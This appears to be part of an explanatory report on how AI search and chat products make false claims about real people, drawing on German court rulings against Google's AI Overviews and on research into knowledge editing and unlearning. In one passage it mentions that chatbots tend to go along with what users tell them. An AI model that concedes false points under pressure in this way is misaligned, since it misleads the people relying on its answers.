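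James Keene, an American author who is suing Google, alleges a particularly clear failure of this kind in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its ordinary search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his complaint alleges that Google stated in May 2025 that he "is serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia", and that the Wikipedia article contained nothing of the sort. If that is right, Google cited a correct source and contradicted it. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a study that found that AI Overviews regularly include facts their cited sources do not support.

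**Adding a warning.** The answer can include a sentence telling readers not to confuse the doctor with the man the court convicted. This is the most precise of these measures, and it removes no true information. However, the provider has to work out who the other person is, and the warning puts an innocent person's name next to a crime. Someone who only wanted the doctor's office hours would learn of a sexual coercion case at his hospital. It would be better to show the warning only when the search already relates to that subject.

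### The Munich publishers

Google's AI Overviews eventually produced a warning of this kind in a dispute that reached LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts. The claimants were a publishing house with an online shop and one of its companies, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. As companies, they have no rights under the GDPR, so they relied on the protection German law gives to a business's reputation. The error was of the same type as in the doctor's case, since Google attributed other firms' conduct to them.

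| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | A search for the shop's name and "Betrugsmasche" (scam) produces an overview that begins "Yes" and describes the shop as known for dubious business practices |
| 26 January | The search produces a different text, also beginning "Yes", with new accusations about bills for phone calls that never took place |
| 2 February | The publishers' lawyers send a formal demand. Google replies the same day that it cannot process complaints at that address and points to an online form, which the lawyers then use |
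| 10 February | A new search produces a text that is similar in its main points |
| 24 February | Google asks for more information |
| Later, before the judgment | Different overviews appear, some of which warn readers not to confuse the shop with a dubious business mentioned in similar contexts |
| 28 May | The court grants most of the injunction the publishers asked for |

Even users who did not suspect the shop could run this search, because Google's autocomplete suggested the word "Betrugsmasche" when they typed the shop's name.

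Both January overviews listed a law firm's article as their first source, although the article warned about another business and did not mention the publishers. The court traced the accusation about phone calls to this article, so excluding the article from searches for the shop would probably have removed that accusation.

Other accusations may have come from a different source. Google showed the court negative customer reviews, some about subscriptions that customers had paid for but never received. One of the overviews claimed that the publishers did not unlock paid digital content, and a model could have got that from such reviews without the law firm's article. The model seems to have mixed real complaints about the shop with someone else's fraud. To fix an answer like this by filtering sources, a provider has to trace each sentence separately, and some of the sources will be legitimate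 criticism.

Google argued that it had met any duty to check the complaint, since the disputed text was no longer available after a revision "through machine learning". That could mean that somebody corrected the text or that the system had changed. A deliberate correction is plausible because the warning addresses the confusion the publishers had complained about.

The court did not think the new overviews removed the risk of repetition. In paragraph 83 of the judgment, it accepted that the texts varied and that the original ones were not appearing at the time. But even on Google's own account, the court could not rule out that the algorithms would show them again. Google had also not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did, which is the usual way to remove that risk in German law.

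As evidence about the technology, this finding is modest. The court did not measure how often the claim came back, and "cannot rule out" is a low bar. But it would have been hard for Google to clear. Suppose that each search has a probability *p* of producing the false claim. The chance of seeing it in none of *n* searches is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 3%, the chance of getting 100 clean answers in a row is about 5%. So after 100 clean answers, there is still a real possibility that three in every hundred searches produce the accusation of fraud against the publishers. The calculation also assumes that nothing changes between searches, but the web pages, the ranking and the model all change.

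### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

German courts have long held that a search engine operator that merely lists other people's pages has to act only once someone alerts it to an obvious violation of the law. Google argued that an overview was just another way of displaying such pages and that the publishers' complaints had not shown an obvious violation.

LG München I disagreed, first because of how the overviews were written. They answered the question with "Yes", sorted the accusations under their own headings and ended with advice on what to do, and none of the linked pages had this structure. More importantly, none of those pages connected the publishers with the dubious firms. The court held that this connection was a new statement, and that Google was responsible for it because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence the algorithms.

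The leniency towards search engines also rests on practical grounds that the court did not find here. An operator usually can't investigate whether a stranger's website is accurate, but it can check its own summary against the source pages without contacting anybody. People also need search engines to find their way around the web, but they don't need AI Overviews for that, since the links are still there.

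Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that being able to check a statement does not generally free its author from liability. The overview read as a complete answer and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check all the links anyway.

The most interesting argument for people seeking a correction is that, if Google had to act only on obvious violations, victims of a less obvious falsehood could have been left with no one to hold to account. The publishers could not have sued the law firm or any other linked website over the confusion, because none of them was responsible for it.

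This reasoning fits the Munich facts very well, but it fits less well where a web page contains the false claim and the overview repeats it accurately. The court still held Google responsible for accusations that might have come from customer reviews, on the grounds that Google had reformulated them and made them its own. Google must do more to comply with that part of the judgment, since comparing the summary with its sources would not have revealed an error.

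The injunction covers specific statements as they appeared in the two January overviews, and each breach carries a fine of up to €250,000. It is not limited to Germany. The court refused to ban two other statements. One was that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector, which they had not shown to be false. The other did not appear in either overview.

Google had objected that the publishers did not specify which searches the ban should apply to, but the court considered that unnecessary. Google, not the publishers, therefore has to account for reworded searches. It can't safely comply by dropping one article or fixing one search if another search might bring back the same claim. It could run a checker over every overview that mentions the publishers, but such programs make errors. The safest option would be to show no overviews about them, which would give a narrowly worded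 ban quite a broad effect.

The judgment is interim, based on evidence such as sworn statements rather than a full trial. Some reports, including *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026), date it to 12 June, but the judgment itself is dated 28 May. Google announced an appeal and pointed out that the decision was not yet final, according to Security Management, a magazine for security professionals. There seems to be no published decision on the appeal so far.

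### The order from Aachen

The doctor wrote to Google on the day he found out about the false answer and explained the mix-up. Google told him it would take no action. It still refused to act after a lawyer's letter on 15 September, so he went to the regional court in Aachen (LG Aachen). On 24 September 2026, less than four weeks after his colleague's discovery, the court banned three versions of the text (case 8 O 268/26). The court did not hear Google first, according to the law firm Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*.

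LG Aachen expressly followed the Munich reasoning and applied it to AI Mode. The doctor's case was easier to prove than the publishers'. Whether he had received a suspended sentence was a matter of fact, he swore that he never had, and the judges already knew that the prosecution had involved somebody else. This might encourage someone in Holmen's position, because a sworn statement was enough, whereas OpenAI's procedure seems to call for documents. That was for an urgent interim order, though, which Google might still contest.

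Pfitzer also quotes the court as finding that Google would have discovered the statements were false if it had confronted its own AI with the doctor's objections. This is probably true in his case, but confronting the AI is a poor general test. Chatbots tend to go along with what people tell them, as Ted Rall's did about his supposed erasure, so someone who really had been convicted might get the same concession by denying it firmly enough. A better check would give a model the linked articles and ask which sentence in them identifies the doctor. No sentence did, so Google could have withdrawn the answer without taking his word.

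Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists two similar German rulings from September 2025. A Frankfurt court accepted liability for AI Overviews in principle on competition grounds, and a Hamburg court ruled on something a chatbot had made up. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm reached a related result under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may soon consider the question.

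### False claims that came back

Microsoft's Copilot falsely described the court reporter Martin Bernklau as a child abuser. In August 2024, Bernklau told the technology site The Register that Microsoft had promised Bavaria's data protection authority that it would delete the false content, but that the deletion lasted only three days. After that, Copilot seemed to block his name altogether, although its behaviour kept changing.

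The report that the claims returned therefore rests on Bernklau's word, and Microsoft has not explained what it did in those three days. Their return would be easy to explain, though, because Bernklau's articles about abuse trials were still online. If Microsoft had only removed a stored answer or blocked particular wordings, the assistant could have put the same story together again from its next web search.

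Dropping the pages would have been more thorough, but they were Bernklau's life's work. A correct source would not have helped much either, because the articles were already correct. The model needed an explanation of his connection with them, such as a note that he reported on these trials as a journalist. That note would have had to accompany every search that might bring up the articles. A name block is easier to set up, and Microsoft may have ended up using one.

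Keene's case has lasted much longer. He describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the Apple TV series *Black Bird* dramatises his story. In the series, he is a convicted drug dealer who is offered early release if he can win the confidence of Larry Hall, a prisoner whom the police suspect of several murders. The real Hall is serving a life sentence for kidnapping. When Google stated that Keene was serving life, it seems to have given him Hall's sentence. Pages about the series mention both men, so a search for Keene would keep retrieving material that could lead to the same mistake.

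Keene sued in 2025, and the case is now before a federal court in Illinois. In September 2026 the judge allowed part of it to go ahead. His amended complaint of 14 October, which Bot Mutiny summarises, alleges that he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June. It also alleges that Google apologised privately and blamed an "unknown error" in its AI. The complaint then lists statements from the following year:

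| Date (2026) | Alleged statement in an AI Overview |
|---|---|
| 15 June | Keene is serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina |
| 8 July | He was a "successful drug/gun dealer" |
| 27 September | He is a "former drug-dealing kingpin" |
| 28 September | He received ten years in 1996 for a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy" |

No court has found that Google published any of these claims or that they are false. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October. Earlier, it argued that AI Overviews are a starting point for research, not statements of fact, and pointed to a disclaimer that AI "may include mistakes". The parties dispute whether users saw the disclaimer.

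Even if every quotation is accurate, a list like this can't show how often Google described Keene correctly. He had good reason to keep looking for errors, and people who run enough searches will find some. It is also unknown whether Google tried to fix anything after his first complaints. The June 2026 statement is the most informative because it repeats the life sentence more than a year after he says he first reported it, so either Google left the error alone or its correction didn't last.

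The later statements would be harder to correct. Keene denies that he ever sold guns, faced a weapons charge or was a "kingpin". According to his complaint, an overview about a drug conspiracy becomes false if it adds weapons. There is no second person for a warning to mention, and the source page may be accurate in every other respect. If Google suppressed the overview, readers would go to the links, where they might well find the same words.

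## Changing the model itself: knowledge editing and unlearning

Filtering what an assistant reads doesn't change its weights. If a search finds nothing useful about Holmen, or another company runs the same model without search, the model may still produce the murder story. To remove that tendency, a provider has to change the weights. It can try knowledge editing, to replace one fact with another, or unlearning, to undo the effect of certain training data. Researchers have made both work to some extent on small models, but both tend to change answers about other people too, and neither is well suited to removing a crime that the model made up.

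### Where a model keeps a fact

A language model has no table row for Brian Hood, but a small part of the network may still matter far more than the rest when the model answers a question about him. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for such parts in GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion weights. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and ran each one three times:

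1. In a normal run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every intermediate result.
2. In a second run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the model usually fails to predict "Seattle".
3. In a third run, they leave the noise in but restore one saved result. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that result was important.

The noise cut the probability of the right word by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 sentences. Restoring a single result recovered as much as 8.7 points, almost half. That result came from a middle layer (layers are the successive stages of the model's calculation), when the model processed the last piece of the subject's name. So the model seems to retrieve much of what it has learned about a subject as it reaches the end of the name.

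### The ROME edit

Meng and colleagues treat part of such a layer as a memory that turns keys into values. A key is the list of numbers that the layer computes when the model reads a name. A value is the list that the layer puts out in response, and later layers use it to choose the next words. The layer gets from one to the other by multiplying the key by a grid of weights, *W*. The researchers' method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), replaces *W* with a new grid *W′* that gives one chosen key a new value:

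$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $k_*$ | The key for the person's name, averaged over short random texts that end with the name |
| $v_*$ | The new value. The researchers search for numbers that make the model complete a sentence with the new fact while changing its completion of "[name] is a" as little as possible |
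| $Wk_*$ | The value that the layer gives for this name now, so $v_* - Wk_*$ is the correction it needs |
| $C$ | A grid that records which keys are common, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia. If the columns of a grid $K$ are the keys in the sample, then $C = KK^{\top}$ |
| $C^{-1}$ | The inverse of $C$, which gives less weight to directions that many other keys share |
| $\Lambda$ | The correction, scaled so that the chosen key gets exactly the new value |
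| $\top$ | An instruction to swap rows and columns, so that a column of numbers becomes a row |

The formula follows from two requirements. The new weights must satisfy $W'k_* = v_*$, and apart from that they should fit the old pairs of keys and values as well as possible. Let *V* hold the old values. If *W* was already the best fit, then $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. Adding the requirement for the new fact, with Λ as its Lagrange multiplier, changes this to

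$$W'KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the old equation from the new one leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives the formula for *W′*, and putting that into $W'k_* = v_*$ gives Λ.

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Let *W* and *C* both be the identity grid, which returns every key unchanged. The person who complained has the key (1, 0), and the provider wants the value (0, 1). The layer currently gives (1, 0), so Λ is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), divided by 1, and

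$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Name | Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who complained | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Someone with a similar name | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |
| Someone with a very different name | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

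The edit does what the provider wanted and leaves the very different name alone, but it also moves the similar name from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4). For any other key *k*, the share of the correction that spills over is

$$\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

which is 0.8 for the similar name. An edit that makes the model describe Brian Hood as a whistleblower might therefore push a Brian Wood most of the way there too. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) offers a similar explanation for side effects in real models, which it attributes mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations.

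*C* is meant to limit this spillover. If the Wikipedia sample adds nine copies of the similar name's key to *C*, the share that spills over falls from 80% to about 19%, and the similar name ends up at roughly (0.61, 0.79). Names that are common in Wikipedia get this protection, but most private individuals hardly appear there, so an edit is more likely to disturb them. The risk is even greater for people who share the same name. ROME averages the key over random texts, so the key represents the name rather than a particular person. An edit for one Jeffrey Battle would also affect the other, unless the text before the name made their keys differ.

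### How well a single edit works

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false statements that the model found unlikely, because a model may already be close to stating a true one. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 such edits:

| Method | New answer beats the old one | Also in other wordings | Related subjects keep the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
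| Ordinary further training on the new fact | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

These near-ideal figures may overstate how well ROME works, because the test counts an edit as a success if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else. The edit also works in only one direction. It takes effect when the model processes the person's name, so it would do little for a question that leaves the name out, such as "Which Trondheim father killed his sons?" Meng and colleagues note that the reversed statement needs a separate edit.

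Meng and colleagues' own example gives a more serious reason for caution. They edited GPT-2 XL to state that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The edited model stated this in other wordings too, but it also described him as known for inventing the first vaccine. The researchers acknowledge that even after a successful edit, a model will produce plausible new claims that are probably false. They present ROME as a tool for studying models, not a practical way to correct them on a large scale.

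For someone who requests a correction, the new false claims could be as bad as the old error. If a provider corrected Hood's role, for example, the model might then generate the false claim that he had received a whistleblower's award.

### An edit needs a true answer

Editing research usually writes a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Max Schrems", "date of birth" and a date. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) defines an edit as replacing the object while keeping the subject and relation. This suits Schrems's case well, since there is exactly one right date. ChatGPT gave three different wrong dates, but that doesn't matter for the edit, because ROME needs only the date to insert.

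Hood's case also fits reasonably well, because the bribery scandal was real, he had a role in it, and the provider can replace "convicted" with "whistleblower".

Holmen's case doesn't fit, because there is no true crime to replace the invented one. The provider could try to insert "none" as the crime he committed, or "private individual" as his occupation. But the standard tests insert ordinary answers such as a city, a profession or a relative, so they are weak evidence of how well this would work. The model could also generate a different false accusation that doesn't involve the edited relation. And inserting his real occupation might lead to the same kind of guessing as with Curie.

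### Related facts and real errors

When one fact changes, others usually change with it. A model edited to state that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp should also state that he is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edits carry over to such related facts and leave other facts unchanged. They collected 4,000 edits, with roughly 19 to 27 test questions each, and applied ROME and two other methods to models with up to 20 billion weights. They counted only successful edits, and only questions whose underlying facts the model had got right before the edit.

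Average accuracy was still only 38% to 66%, depending on the model, the method and the kind of fact. The edits carried over well to other names for the same subject, with at least 86.8% accuracy. Accuracy was much lower on facts that follow logically from an edit, especially for well-known subjects. On one model, ROME's accuracy on these facts was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, probably because a model has many more connected facts about a celebrity.

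The most worrying result for a person who complains is that an edit can damage other facts about the same subject. On GPT-2 XL, only 34% to 39% of the facts that the edit should not have touched were still right afterwards. Correcting someone's birthday could make the model get their university wrong. This is easy to understand from the ROME formula, in which the new value replaces the layer's entire output for the name, not just the birthday. The method uses the sentence "[name] is a" to try to preserve the rest, but this covers only a small part of it.

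Cohen and colleagues also looked at 200 failures for each combination of method and model. In at least 68% of them, the model declined to answer or produced something wrong or irrelevant, rather than keeping its old answer.

ROME did better on larger models, so it might well do better on a current model than on these. But stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, beat ROME by more than 10 points on one model and by 29 on another. The line about Holmen in a system prompt uses the same method, and it is much easier to undo than a change to the weights.

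Another weakness of most early tests was that nobody had checked whether the models were wrong before the edit. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the unedited Llama 2 already answered between 37% and 61% of the questions correctly on three widely used test sets. They therefore collected more than 6,000 errors that three small models had made, on subjects from art to technology, and tried seven editing methods on them.

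FT-M, a form of further training, had scored almost 100% on the older tests, but in newer testing it corrected only about 60% of the errors on two of the three models. The score for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can insert many facts at once, dropped by a similar amount. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) cites, also re-examines how researchers evaluate edits outside artificial tests.

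GRACE was the best method at correcting the answer to the original question. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and keeps its corrections in a separate store. However, models with GRACE did worse on rewordings of the question than they had with no correction. A person who tested only the question they had complained about would think the problem was solved.

Side effects were large here too. On Llama 3 and Mistral, five of the seven methods left fewer than 40% of the model's answers to other questions about the same subject unchanged. FT-M did best, leaving about 80% unchanged on Mistral. Huang and colleagues counted every changed answer as a side effect, even if it went from wrong to right, so these figures slightly overstate the damage.

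They also told the edited models, up to ten times in a row, that their answers were wrong. On Llama 2, the edited answers soon changed whichever method was used. On the other two models, edits made with ROME and MEMIT held up well, while those made with GRACE or statements in the prompt were easier to overturn. This is one advantage of changing the weights, because a user convinced that Hood went to prison may well argue with the assistant.

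### Adding more edits

Each correction request would lead to another edit, and a later edit can damage an earlier one. In the two-number example, suppose the person with the similar name really was convicted, and the provider makes a second edit to give the key (0.8, 0.6) the value (1, 0). This edit works, but it also moves the first person's value from (0, 1) to (0.8, −0.12), most of the way back to the value that the first edit replaced. The provider could avoid this by calculating both edits together, but correction requests arrive at different times.

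Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Akshat Gupta and colleagues, *Model editing at scale leads to gradual and catastrophic forgetting*, whose title roughly describes the problem.

AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues published in 2024, restricts each edit to the "null space", the directions in which a change has no effect on the keys that the provider wants to protect. In the example, the provider would replace $C^{-1}k_*$ with (0.36, −0.48), the part of (1, 0) that is perpendicular to (0.8, 0.6). The first person still gets the value (0, 1), and the similar name now keeps its original value.

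However, the very different name, which the original edit left alone, now moves from (0, 1) to about (1.33, −0.33), because keys with only two numbers leave no other direction for the change. Keys in a real layer have thousands of numbers, which leaves far more room, but the layer also has to handle a vast number of names, and the method can protect only those that the provider includes.

Research in 2026 has focused on this problem. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* assumes that corrections arrive one after another, which it rightly calls more realistic than making them all at once. Its suppression of old knowledge sounds closer to what Holmen needs, but it still defines an edit as replacing one answer with another. *More Edits, More Stable* studies how a normalisation step affects repeatedly edited models.

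An edit can also reveal that someone complained. In a ROME edit, every row of the change to the weights is a multiple of the same row, which is what "rank-one" means. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use this pattern to find the edited layer, and how to infer from the altered weights which relation the edit changed. This matters little for ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI does not release. With a model like Gemma, anyone who downloads the weights could look for signs of a correction about criminal convictions.

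### What unlearning aims at

Unlearning doesn't need a true fact to insert, which makes it look more suitable for Holmen. Its usual aim, as *KUDA* (2026) states it, is

$$M_{\theta'}(y \mid x) \approx M_{\text{re}}(y \mid x)$$

Here *M*<sub>θ′</sub> is the model after unlearning, and *M*<sub>re</sub> is a model trained from scratch without the data to be unlearned. *y* | *x* means an answer *y* to a text *x*. The two models should give every answer with about the same probability.

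This is a sensible goal for a true private detail. If an old conviction appears only in a handful of articles, a model that never saw them should be unable to mention it. The same approach would partly help Bernklau, since a model trained without his court reports would be less likely to connect him with the crimes. But it would also remove the model's information about his life's work.

Unlearning has the wrong goal for Holmen's case. Models invent most about people they have little or no data on, and the murder story may never have been in the training text. A model that had never seen his name might tell the same story or a different one. Unlearning could therefore fully meet its own definition of success and still leave him no better off.

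*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained with a separate component for a subject, so that researchers can switch the component off later. With the Harry Potter component off, the model's results on 200 questions matched those of a model retrained without the books. When the researchers gave it the opening words of the first novel, it no longer mentioned Hogwarts, but it still continued the text fluently, writing about a city council and an association of colleges. The method can't be used on a model already in use, because the developer has to build in the component from the start.

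### How unlearning works

The simplest method, gradient ascent, is training in reverse. The developer runs the unwanted text through the model and adjusts the weights to lower the probability it gives to each next word in that text. The adjustments stay just as strong however unlikely the text has become, which can wreck the model.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes less as it goes. Let *r* be the probability that the changed model gives to a passage, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO tries to make the following quantity small:

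$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\ln\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

A setting β, usually 0.1, controls how far the model may drift. At the start *r* is 1, and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. Once the passage has become ten billion times less likely, which is not extreme for a long passage, NPO pushes less than a fifth as hard as it did at the start.

### Removing a person

In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove models' knowledge of real people. They chose 200 of the most famous, such as Stephen King, and wrote more than 13,000 questions and prompts about them and another 11,000 about closely related subjects. After a model unlearns King, it should be unable to name the author of *The Shining* but still able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

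People outside an AI company usually can't find every training document that mentions a person. So the researchers had the model write descriptions of each person and used those as the text to unlearn. They did this for 100 people, starting from the original model each time. The table gives the results for Llama 3 with eight billion weights. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure roughly how much of the right answer's wording appears in the reply.

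| Method | Facts about the person | Related facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 |
| Training the model to decline | 33.1 | 67.4 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 12.8 | 55.7 |

NPO removed about two thirds of what the model could output about the person and about a fifth of what it could output about related subjects. It barely changed the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, but lowered its score on a trivia test from 53.5 to 41.2. Of the four methods in the table, the prompt instruction removed the most from Llama 3 and did the most harm to related facts. It was much less effective on Phi-3, a smaller model, where the score for facts about the person fell only from 51.8 to 36.0.

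The average for training the model to decline combines very different scores, including 13.4 on ordinary questions and 72.7 when the researchers asked the model to fill in a blank in a sentence. The model still had the facts but had mostly learned not to answer questions about them.

These scores measure only how many true facts disappear, but for a correction request it also matters what replaces them. Jin and colleagues found that models trained to decline usually did so, while models changed by gradient ascent or NPO tended to give a wrong answer instead. A wrong answer may be acceptable to someone who wants a private fact kept secret, but it is nearly the opposite of what someone wants when they complain about a falsehood, because it replaces a true statement about them with a false one.

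RWKU also covers only famous people, because the test needed people about whom the models had learned many facts. Binns and Edwards suggest that unlearning may work best for people whom a model has learned something about but who appear in few enough documents to remove, possibly including Binns himself. He does seem to appear in few enough documents for this to be practical, but a model probably made up the false quotation attributed to him, and unlearning those documents would not stop a model from making up another.

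### Whether the facts come back

Facts that seem to have been removed from a model are often only hidden. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) summarises earlier work on removing dangerous knowledge from models. That work found that a little targeted retraining can often bring the knowledge back, and that much of it may remain in the weights. Anyone can retrain a model they have downloaded, though few users of ChatGPT could retrain it.

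Ordinary conversation can bring back knowledge that was supposedly removed from a model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) points out that most tests use only one question. When its researchers asked models to correct themselves, or led up to a question through earlier exchanges, some of the removed knowledge returned. Earlier exchanges with a similar structure tended to bring back more. An employer could trigger this without trying to get round the fix, just by asking an assistant about an applicant and then adding "Are you sure?"

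In RWKU, indirect prompts also brought facts back. Multiple-choice questions and questions that described the person and asked for the name were among the more effective. The researchers also tried prompts in French, German and Spanish. A January 2026 survey, *Unlearning in LLMs*, still lists other languages, very large models and guaranteeing that the data are gone as open problems. A Norwegian who complained about an English answer would have to test in both Norwegian and English.

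Web search can undo the effect of unlearning even when the user isn't trying to get around it. If the assistant retrieves an article about the person, the model can repeat the article's claims, however its weights have been changed.

### The cost of many requests

Computing time is not the main obstacle. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, timed eight unlearning methods on models with seven billion weights, and each step took between four and nine seconds on eight ordinary data-centre processors. The greater cost is the damage to the rest of the model. The table gives some of their results for BBC news articles, again as scores out of 100:

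| Model | Facts from the removed articles | Facts from other articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| After NPO | 0 | 0 |
| After NPO with a restraint that keeps other answers close to the original | 49.0 | 45.4 |

Retraining worked as intended. The score for the removed articles stayed above zero because a model can guess some of the answers. NPO alone left the model unable to answer either kind of question. With the restraint, the model lost almost a fifth of its score on the other articles and still kept half of the excess knowledge that retraining removed.

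Lee and colleagues then increased the amount of text from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The models became less useful as the amount grew. When they split the text into four requests and handled them one after another, usefulness also tended to fall significantly with each request. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) reports that earlier research found that many methods handle large or repeated requests poorly.

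Binns and Edwards used these results to estimate how many people's requests a provider could handle. They expected performance to degrade significantly once requests reached the hundreds of thousands, and compared this with the roughly three million search delisting requests that Google processed in five years. But they misread MUSE's figures of 0.8 million and 3.3 million tokens as numbers of documents, so the amounts of text were hundreds of times smaller than they thought.

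If a news article has about 1,000 tokens, the smaller amount is about 800 articles and the larger about 3,300. If each person's request covered one article, fewer than a thousand requests would cause the damage that Binns and Edwards expected from hundreds of thousands. Three million requests would total three billion tokens, about 900 times the most that Lee and colleagues tried.

This is a rough estimate. Lee and colleagues had only just trained their small models on these articles, and a much larger model might do better. Their measure of usefulness also covers only questions about similar news stories, not everything an assistant does. But the mistake clearly makes unlearning look more practical than the evidence suggests. Binns and Edwards also write that going from the smaller amount to the larger did not reduce usefulness much further. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because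 a method that has already brought the score to zero can't reduce it further.

RWKU, which counts people directly, found an even lower limit. When Jin and colleagues tried to remove a model's knowledge of several people at once, gradient ascent began to break the model at 30 people. NPO could not remove the group without damaging the rest of the model. Training the model to decline to answer was more stable and had little effect on related facts, but in the tests on one person at a time it had mostly hidden the facts instead of removing them.

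Google's three million requests come to about 50,000 a month. A provider could process each month's requests together, which Binns and Edwards consider better than handling them one at a time. It could not collect requests for much longer than that, because the GDPR normally gives it one month to respond. Even with only one short article per person, each monthly batch would be about 15 times the largest amount of text in MUSE, and the next batch would start from a model that the previous one had already damaged.

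Knowledge editing may scale somewhat better. According to Binns and Edwards, MEMIT's developers claim that it can insert tens of thousands of facts. That is still about 1% of the three million requests Google received, though assistants may receive far fewer. MEMIT was also one of the methods that did much worse on real errors.

### What providers have used, and what happens at the next model

In December 2024, Binns and Edwards wrote that providers did not offer unlearning or editing and preferred filters, if they offered anything. No provider has said that it used either method for Hood, Turley, Schrems, Holmen or anyone else whose case is public. In its guide for people who want personal data removed from ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI commits to a result without explaining the method. It could be using editing or unlearning, but a filter or an instruction would also be consistent with the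 guide and much easier to set up.

If a provider did change a model's weights to fix a false claim about someone, the fix would last only as long as those weights were in use. Binns and Edwards put the average interval between new versions of GPT at 33 months. That now looks far too long, because OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 between August and December 2025.

An edit could survive if the provider built the next version by training the edited model further. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* cites a 2025 finding that the training that turns a base model into an assistant largely preserves the places where the model stores knowledge. This makes it plausible that an edit would survive, at least if it was made to the base model, but the finding is not based on a test of edits.

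If the provider trains the next model from scratch, the edit is lost. The provider can't copy it over, because the key for Hood's name and the value that describes him as a whistleblower are lists of numbers that work only in the old network. It would have to calculate new ones and check again for damage to similar names and to other facts about him. It can reuse the rest of the file, including the false claim, the correct fact and the test questions.

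A provider training a new model can leave documents out of the training text, which is the most reliable form of unlearning and costs little extra. This could help with confusions that come from particular pages. But since Holmen first asked ChatGPT who he was, news sites around the world have printed his name next to the murder of his sons, in articles explaining that it never happened. A model trained on these articles may learn that ChatGPT made up the story, or it may garble them as earlier models garbled reports about Hood. If the provider leaves them out, it removes the best evidence that Holmen is innocent.

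## Whether suppressing a claim counts in law as correcting it

Providers suppress false claims about people so that users stop seeing them, but rarely, if ever, remove them from the model itself. Whether suppressing them satisfies EU data protection law is unsettled, though two pending complaints by noyb could settle it. American defamation law does not require a provider to correct a false claim, but a provider that ignores a complaint is more likely to lose in court.

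### What the GDPR requires

Holmen's complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which, as noyb explains, requires a company to take all reasonable steps to correct or delete inaccurate personal data promptly. Whether data are inaccurate depends partly on what the company uses them for. Article 16 gives the person a right to rectification, with no exception for cases where correction is difficult. Article 17 gives a right to erasure, but only on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing, and freedom of expression can outweigh it.

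OpenAI has a stronger defence under Article 5 than under Article 16. If no reasonable step would correct Schrems's date of birth, OpenAI has arguably complied with Article 5. Article 16 doesn't mention reasonable steps, so Schrems can argue that technical difficulty doesn't excuse OpenAI.

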